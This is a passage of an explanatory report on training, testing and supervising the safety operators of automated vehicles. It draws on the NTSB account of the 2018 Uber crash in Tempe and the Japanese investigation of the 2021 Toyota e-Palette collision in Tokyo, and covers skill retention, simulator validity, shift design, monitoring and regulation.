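Other driving skills can last for weeks or years after training. Medical Xpress' *Drivers education for older drivers remains for 2 years, HF/E researcher finds* (2013) describes a follow-up by Matthew Romoser of older drivers who had learned to look around properly at junctions by practising in a simulator and watching videos of their own driving. The benefit remained two years later. In a randomised trial of a course in predicting hazards, trained drivers did better than untrained ones about nine days after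 the course and again after ten weeks, with no significant decline in between.

These results are encouraging for the looking and noticing parts of an override. But a driver can practise at junctions many times a day, and she may never get another chance to practise on a silent failure.

Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because automation does most of their flying and they seldom use some of the skills they learned. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, 2014) cites a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues in which pilots' cognitive skills deteriorated significantly after four months without flying. Casner's team tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning remained strong, even among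 those who said they rarely practised. They did worse at mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

If drivers are similar, someone who trained last year will still brake and steer well but may be slower to work out that the car has gone wrong. A refresher that only repeats the handover drill would practise the skills that need it least. The comparison isn't exact, since pilots build up their flying skills over thousands of hours and a driver may have learned the handover sequence from a 15-minute slideshow. On the other hand, most owners of automated cars still drive by hand around town, which should maintain their steering and braking skills.

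Operators also learn from using the automation between the course and the test, and this may work against the training. In one study on real roads, people new to level 2 automation reported that as they got used to it, they did more unrelated tasks at the wheel and felt less uncomfortable about not watching closely. A trainer who retests people after three months should therefore ask how much they have used the automation. Two drivers with the same certificate may perform differently because they have forgotten different amounts, or because one has learned from 5,000 trouble-free miles that she doesn't need to watch closely.

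### From the simulator to the road

A simulator is more reliable for comparing two courses than for predicting how well either will work in traffic. Researchers call the first kind of reliability relative validity and the second absolute validity. When Eriksson and colleagues compared takeovers in a simulator and on the road, drivers took an average of 1.4 seconds longer in the simulator. In this case, a pass mark in seconds set in the simulator would be too lenient on the road.

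Driving after a takeover may also differ between simulators and test tracks. On Volvo's track, nobody crashed, and peak accelerations were 1.2 to 1.3 times as high after automation as in manual driving, compared with 1.7 times or even two to three times in earlier simulator experiments. Pipkorn and colleagues suspect that simulators exaggerate the problem, perhaps because drivers can't feel the car move. But the track drivers also heard the takeover request several seconds before the cones came into view, while the simulator drivers got the request and the obstacle together. The experiment can't show how much of the difference each of these explains.

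A trainer needs to know whether what people learn in training carries over to the road. Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda (2019) tested this in *On-Road Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Training*. They trained 60 inexperienced people with a video tutorial in the car, an augmented reality program or a virtual reality simulator. Everyone then went out on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. The results suggested that people trained in virtual or augmented reality responded to takeover requests faster than those who had watched the video.

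This is encouraging for simulator training, but it only concerns how quickly people respond to takeover requests. No one has shown that practising silent failures in a simulator makes people better at catching them on a road. That would be hard to test, because an experimenter can't let a car drive at a lorry in real traffic to see whether the driver brakes. The nearest safe substitute is a test track with a soft obstacle, such as Volvo's balloon car, and a safety driver with a second set of controls.

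### A protocol for testing a course

The following protocol is for a course that teaches private drivers of level 2 cars to override silent failures.

1. Before anyone drives, the trainer writes the scenes and labels each one using the cost rule. She also sets the last moment at which braking could still prevent a collision, and counts any later override as missed. The first input is 2 degrees of steering or 10% of the brake.
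2. She recruits 290 drivers, which allows for a tenth of them to drop out, and assigns them at random to the new course or the existing briefing. Both groups spend the same time in the simulator.
3. She waits three months. Each person can meet a first silent failure only once, so anyone she tests on the day of the course is no use for testing how long it lasts. If she can afford only one date, the later one is better, because a course that still works after three months must have worked to begin with.
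4. Each driver supervises half an hour of uneventful driving, then a scene in which the car brakes late but safely, and then one silent failure. A van follows close behind throughout.
5. Straight after the failure, the trainer asks what the driver saw and what she expected the car to do.
6. The driver then does 40 short runs in shuffled order, half with failures and half alarming but fault-free, from which the trainer calculates d′.
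7. If there is money left, new drivers from both groups of students meet the single failure on a test track. There will be too few to count misses, but their margins should differ in the same direction as in the simulator.

The course passes if the trained group missed fewer first failures and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The interval for any rise in needless overrides should also stay below 7 percentage points, for the reason given above, though a car that fails more often needs a different limit. In the fault-free scene, the trained drivers shouldn't brake harder than the others or leave the van a smaller gap. A course that meets the first condition but fails the others has made drivers more willing to override without teaching them to recognize when they should, and it should include more practice at leaving the car alone.

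### Passing or failing one operator

A company that employs safety operators has to judge whether each operator is ready, as well as whether the course works. Testing an operator on a single silent failure is unreliable, because someone who would miss 28% of such failures still has a 72% chance of passing.

There is no established pass mark to copy. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, asked what a driving examiner should look for in a level 3 car. Eight Dutch assessors, who train other examiners, sat in a car with a hidden human driver and talked through what they were doing in real traffic jams. From the transcripts, the researchers proposed four things to assess:

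- whether the candidate checks all round the car after a request;
- whether she looks for the reason behind it;
- whether she takes over unprompted when the car is holding up traffic;
- whether she confirms which mode the car is in.

They say that these still need testing on ordinary drivers before anyone sets a standard, and that a 30-minute driving test is too short to show whether a candidate can keep paying attention.

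Examiners of safety operators should be careful with the third item. The assessors took over 43 times without a request, and they often said they did it to keep up with the traffic or to avoid annoying other drivers. In most of those cases the car was probably handling the situation. Taking over did little harm, but an exam that rewarded it might teach operators to step in whenever they disliked how the car drove.

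The 40 short runs can serve as an individual exam. As a starting point, a company could require at least 16 correct overrides in the 20 failures and no more than two needless ones in the 20 fault-free runs. The table gives the chance that each of the three kinds of operator described earlier would pass.

| Operator's usual performance | Enough correct overrides | Few enough needless ones | Passes both |
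|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained: 60% hits, 5% false alarms | 5% | 92% | 5% |
| More willing: 85% hits, 20% false alarms | 83% | 21% | 17% |
| Better judgement: 85% hits, 5% false alarms | 83% | 92% | 77% |

About one good operator in four would fail through bad luck, so the company should allow a second attempt with new scenes. About 95% of good operators would then pass, but the more willing operator's chance of passing would also rise from 17% to 31%, even though she overrides needlessly in a fifth of fault-free scenes.

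## Keeping operators able and free to intervene on the road

An operator knows she is being watched during an exam, but on an ordinary shift she may be alone, driving the same loop for the seventieth time in a car that almost never requires her to intervene. The operators in two well-documented collisions, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in Tokyo in 2021, had both taken long training courses. Much of what went wrong resulted from how their employers had arranged the work.

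### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own prototype system, which did all the driving on a mapped route while a single safety operator sat behind the wheel. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data and on video of the operator.

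| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 107 metres ahead; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The system switches between "unknown object" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle but does not predict that she will enter its lane | Looking down |
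| 1.5 | It detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and holds back its braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | It is still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | It is travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel, which switches off the automation |

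She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to deal with any real emergency during that second. The car did not alert the operator to the emergency, so this was a silent failure even though the system had by then detected the danger.

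An attentive operator would probably have had time to stop. The road had working streetlights, and investigators found it much brighter than it appears in the dashcam video. The pedestrian was in plain view when the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact. NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. This limit looks slightly strict, because the calculation seems to subtract the car's stopping time (2.1 seconds) from the time to impact, but a car takes longer to cover the same distance when braking than at a constant speed. On the same figures, the car needed about 21 metres to stop and still had that much road until roughly 1.2 seconds before impact. That would give the operator about 2.7 seconds from the bend, but she looked up too late on either calculation.

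Video of the rest of the trip shows that while the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down at the spot where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. On the same stretch of road in the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

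She could still take over when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, logged the event and switched the automation back on. An instructor running a handover drill would have found little to correct in that response.

### What her training had covered

Uber's course lasted at least three weeks. Trainees learned the system's limits and the ban on phones, and they practised keeping their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. On a closed course they faced motorised dummies, including some that imitated jaywalkers. They had to pass a written test and a driving test, then worked with a mentor on public roads. Between her training and the crash, the operator completed the Tempe route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor.

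More lessons of this kind would probably not have helped. Failure exposure would have been more likely to help. The NTSB doesn't say whether the automation was driving when trainees encountered the dummies. If it wasn't, they may never have experienced the car failing to detect a pedestrian while they relied on it. But failure exposure teaches people to check more carefully, and it probably wouldn't have stopped someone from watching a television show at work.

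Uber's supervisors could have discovered the operator's phone use without any new training. The company filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

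Regular checks would have taken little time. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, or about 16 operators each. Watching five minutes of video per operator per week would have taken each supervisor 80 minutes. Five minutes would very likely have been enough to catch an operator who looked down for a third of the trip.

Uber also relied on operators to report their own violations and each other's. Then, in September and October 2017, it cut the crew from two people to one, which removed the colleague most likely to notice an operator using a phone. Uber replaced the laptop on which the second person had logged events with a simpler tablet that the driver could use, and the change let it run more cars. Other companies, including GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

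The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency among the contributing factors. None of its six recommendations was for a better operator training course.

### The shuttle that an operator restarted

On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette, an electric shuttle with a top speed of 19 km/h, collided with a visually impaired athlete at a junction in the Paralympic village in Tokyo, causing a minor leg injury. The operator was paying attention, but accounts differ on what he did.

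According to CarSifu's *Toyota halts all self-driving e-Palettes after Olympic village accident*, Toyota's president initially said that the shuttle had stopped and was about to turn under the operator's joystick control. Toyota (2021) gave a fuller account four days after the collision. The shuttle had detected a person and stopped, and the operator had judged the way clear and restarted it. He then began to slow the shuttle, the automatic brakes came on, and he pressed the emergency stop, but too late to prevent the collision.

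The official report, *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), by Japan's investigation committee for automated vehicle accidents (自動運転車事故調査委員会), differs from both versions. The shuttle was in automatic mode, in which the operator could not steer. It was slowing for the crossing, and the operator pressed "GO" just before it came to a full stop. As it sped up again, the athlete turned towards the crossing. The operator pressed "SLOW DOWN" just before the athlete stepped out, and the committee judged that the operator had anticipated the danger too late.

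*How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation?* (Martelaro, Fox and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an operator overriding the system because he wrongly assumed that the pedestrian could see. "Overriding" is a loose description, because pressing "GO" was the normal way to set off again after the shuttle had slowed for someone at a crossing, so Toyota had given that decision to the operator. It is also unclear whether the shuttle had slowed for the athlete it later hit, who turned towards the crossing only about four seconds before the shuttle finally stopped.

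Pressing "GO" also stopped the shuttle from reacting to people on the pavement beside the crossing, though the shuttle still checked the part of the crossing in its own lane. From then on, the operator had to watch for anyone about to step off the kerb.

He had received plenty of training. Toyota's operators had about 33 hours of driving instruction, including simulated near misses, and about 98 hours of online classes before they practised in the village. Their instructions also advised them to slow down early at crossings because the shuttle checked only a narrow area there. A course on silent failures would not have covered the decision that mattered in Tokyo, which was when to let a vehicle proceed after it had stopped as a precaution. Operators who have a "GO" button need to practise deciding when not to press it.

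Other people's decisions contributed too. Toyota had asked for traffic signals at the junction, but the organisers used guides instead. The security company had taught its guides to hold back pedestrians, although pedestrians had priority over the shuttles. An operator who saw a guide holding people back had some reason to expect a clear crossing. Jiji Press' *選手村事故、書類送検 自動運転バス操作のトヨタ社員* (2022) reports that the police nevertheless concluded that the operator's negligence had caused the collision and that the vehicle had no fault, and referred him to prosecutors.

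Toyota had announced the shuttle as a level 4 vehicle with a safety operator on board, but the investigators classed the service as level 2. Anyone who planned the junction around the announced level would have underestimated how much the shuttle depended on its operator.

### What a stop costs the operator

On a busy day, pressing the e-Palette's emergency stop could interrupt up to 11 shuttles full of athletes. The stop cut all power, and the operator then had to call the control room, which told every other shuttle in service to pull in at a nearby stop. A specialist came out to restart the vehicle, which then went back to the depot.

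The staff were also under pressure to get everything right. Toyota Times' *Akio Toyoda Visits the e-Palette Operation Support Team* (2021), an article on Toyota's own website, describes the support team as nervous and believing there was "zero tolerance for mistakes". The article doesn't show that this made any operator hesitate.

Operators used the emergency stop 42 times during the Olympic period, more than once a day. In the first 12 days of the Paralympic period they used it three times, including during the collision. The drop could reflect better software, more experience, fewer trips or a growing reluctance to halt the service. A company that sees such a drop should ask its operators about it before treating it as good news.

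At Uber, operators who took over were supposed to press one of two icons, for a hazardous or a non-hazardous takeover, and report to a supervisor later. This collects the facts quickly and fairly neutrally. But when the system held back its braking in an emergency, Uber expected the operator to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent, and not because the system had misclassified something. An operator who follows that literally has to wait until she is certain, and by then she may not have enough distance left to avoid the collision.

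A company should promise never to penalise an operator for a needless stop made in good faith. A reprimand gives the operator a personal reason not to stop, even though it doesn't make stopping any more dangerous, so she waits for stronger evidence than the situation warrants. The promise has to cover informal penalties too, such as worse shifts, a lower bonus or a ranking by number of interventions. It doesn't cover phone use, which is a choice rather than a judgement about the road.

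Needless stops still matter because a following vehicle may hit the test car. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its automation driving between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the fatal crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed hard braking, but the figure is a reason not to assume that every stop is harmless. If one operator stops far more often than colleagues on the same route, some simulator practice at letting the car drive is a better response than a warning letter.

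The operator also needs a way to raise a concern without stopping the car. After the crash, Uber let any employee report a safety concern and ask the company to suspend testing. This could help someone like Dana, who might find it easier to object to a software version in writing than to contradict her manager while the car is moving.

### Crews, shifts and cameras

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with different working conditions.

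| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Checks on attention | Rare reviews of video | A chime when the operator looks away for several seconds, and a report to her supervisor |
| Top speed in testing | 45 mph | 25 mph |
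| Volvo's automatic braking | Off while Uber's system drove | On |

The NTSB said the second operator and the attention monitoring began to address the problems it had found. Uber made all the changes together and then tested on a one-mile loop, so no one can tell from its experience which change helped most.

A second person is most useful if the company divides the work. Uber's new crews partly did this. The person at the wheel only watched and took over, while the other logged events and served as a backup observer. Laboratory pairs without such a division caught no more failures than people working alone. A colleague's presence might still have prevented the Tempe crash, because few people would stream a show for 40 minutes beside someone who might report them. Kelly (2021) reports in *Toyota to restart self-driving Olympic village vehicles with more safety staff* that the Tokyo shuttles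 returned to service with two safety staff aboard instead of one.

Shorter shifts are sensible, but Uber's new limits would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash. The operator had started her shift nearly two and a half hours earlier but had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Martelaro and colleagues cite research in which drivers reacted more slowly the longer they had been disengaged from driving. If attention drops within the first half hour, as advocates of driver training say, a two-hour stint is still long. Two trained operators can swap seats at a planned stop every 30 minutes, which takes little effort and gives both practice at each job.

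How well a gaze monitor works depends on how long it lets the operator look away before it chimes. In Tempe the operator looked down about six seconds before impact, and she could still have stopped the car by braking fully about 1.2 seconds before impact. A chime after two seconds would have left her about 2.8 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake, while a chime after four seconds would have left about 0.8 seconds, which is too little. The monitor would have helped more earlier in the shift, by repeatedly reporting her long glances to her supervisor.

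A monitor records only where the operator looks, so a trainer could also ask occasional questions at a planned stop, such as what the last pedestrian was doing.

### When to train again

Uber introduced yearly recertification after the crash. No one has shown how often operators need to practise silent failures, so any interval is a guess. In one early experiment, pilots' mental skills had declined after four months without flying, so a short session every three months seems a reasonable start. A company can then lengthen or shorten the interval according to how many failures operators miss at the start of each session, before they have warmed up.

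Operators need training immediately after some changes, even if none is scheduled, because new software, a new route or a different crew can suddenly make their habits out of date. The Tempe operator had begun as an event logger in a two-person crew, and Uber moved her to working alone in October 2017. In Tokyo, the operators had learned their routes among Olympic athletes and then drove among Paralympians, some of whom could not see the shuttle.

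### Controls that allow the right response

Operators can use only the controls they can reach in time. In Las Vegas in 2017, a truck slowly reversed into an automated shuttle that had correctly stopped for it. The attendant had three years' experience driving large buses and had trained with the manufacturer. According to Martelaro and colleagues, the attendant pressed the emergency button but had no time to switch to manual mode and move the shuttle out of the way. The attendant and the operating company said manual mode was never meant for emergencies.

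Stopping was the wrong response there, but it was the only quick one available. Before writing its training course, a company should seat an operator in the vehicle and time each response she might need, such as braking gently, stopping hard, steering, sounding the horn and moving away. If any response takes longer than the hazard allows, she needs a different control, because practice will save only a fraction of a second.

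The e-Palette's emergency stop also cut the power before the driving system had saved its data from the collision, so investigators lost the detailed record of what the sensors had detected. Operators have more reason to trust a no-penalty rule if the vehicle keeps the evidence that could support their decision.

### What the rules require

SAE's guidance on test drivers and AVSC's best practice on selecting them are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract adopts them. When NTSB published its Tempe report, US developers could also choose whether to send the federal regulator a safety self-assessment. NTSB wanted to make the assessments mandatory and have the regulator check that they included adequate monitoring of operators. Arizona asked for a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside but not from those with an operator aboard, in effect treating the operator's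 presence as a safeguard without asking what the operator was doing.

The UK government's code of practice for automated vehicle trials calls for a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready, able and willing to take control. Training can make operators able to take control, but whether they remain willing depends largely on how their employer reacts when they do.

Germany has allowed level 4 vehicles to run without a driver in approved areas since 2021, provided that a "technical supervisor" can approve manoeuvres and switch off the automation remotely. Most of the supervisor's duties depend on signals from the vehicle, so this arrangement has the same weakness as Waymo's when the car makes a mistake without requesting help, and better training for the remote staff can't change that.

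### The case for changing the design instead

The NTSB wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. It cited research showing that they are less likely to notice failures when failures are rare, so improving a car can make its operator a worse safeguard. On this view, people can't watch for failures for hours, and a company should spend its money on the vehicle rather than on training them to do so.

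The Tempe crash supports this argument. Uber's trainers prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators they encountered jaywalkers routinely, yet the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber was using its operators to cover a gap it could have fixed. When it later simulated the crash with revised software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

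Volvo also simulated the crash with its own automatic braking switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are hard to reconcile with NTSB's description of the system. It was designed to respond to pedestrians at up to 43 mph and to reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph, but the car was going about 44 mph. Still, when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scene on a track, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially.

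But designers face the same trade-off as operators, and they also get it wrong. Uber designed its one-second pause to prevent needless braking. The e-Palette's narrow detection area apparently had the same purpose, since the Japanese investigators note that a wider one would have made the shuttle brake for people it was never going to hit. Developers put prototypes on the road partly to discover such mistakes, and someone has to be able to intervene while they do.

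People are also better at intervening than one would expect from this argument. About seven in ten drivers on Volvo's test track avoided the obstacle without help from the car. That rate is far too low for drivers to be the only safeguard, but they are a useful backup to automatic braking, and their performance is worth improving. They had been supervising for only half an hour, which is a reason to keep supervision periods short.

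The evidence against sustained watching is a good reason to stop relying on it alone, but a weaker reason to give up on training. A company can fix the hazards it already knows about, leave the backup braking on and test at lower speeds before it asks an operator to handle the remaining hazards. Lower speeds give the operator more time to intervene and shorten the stopping distance. At 25 mph, the Tempe car would have needed about 7 metres to stop instead of 21, and would have taken more than nine seconds to cover the 107 metres between it and the pedestrian.
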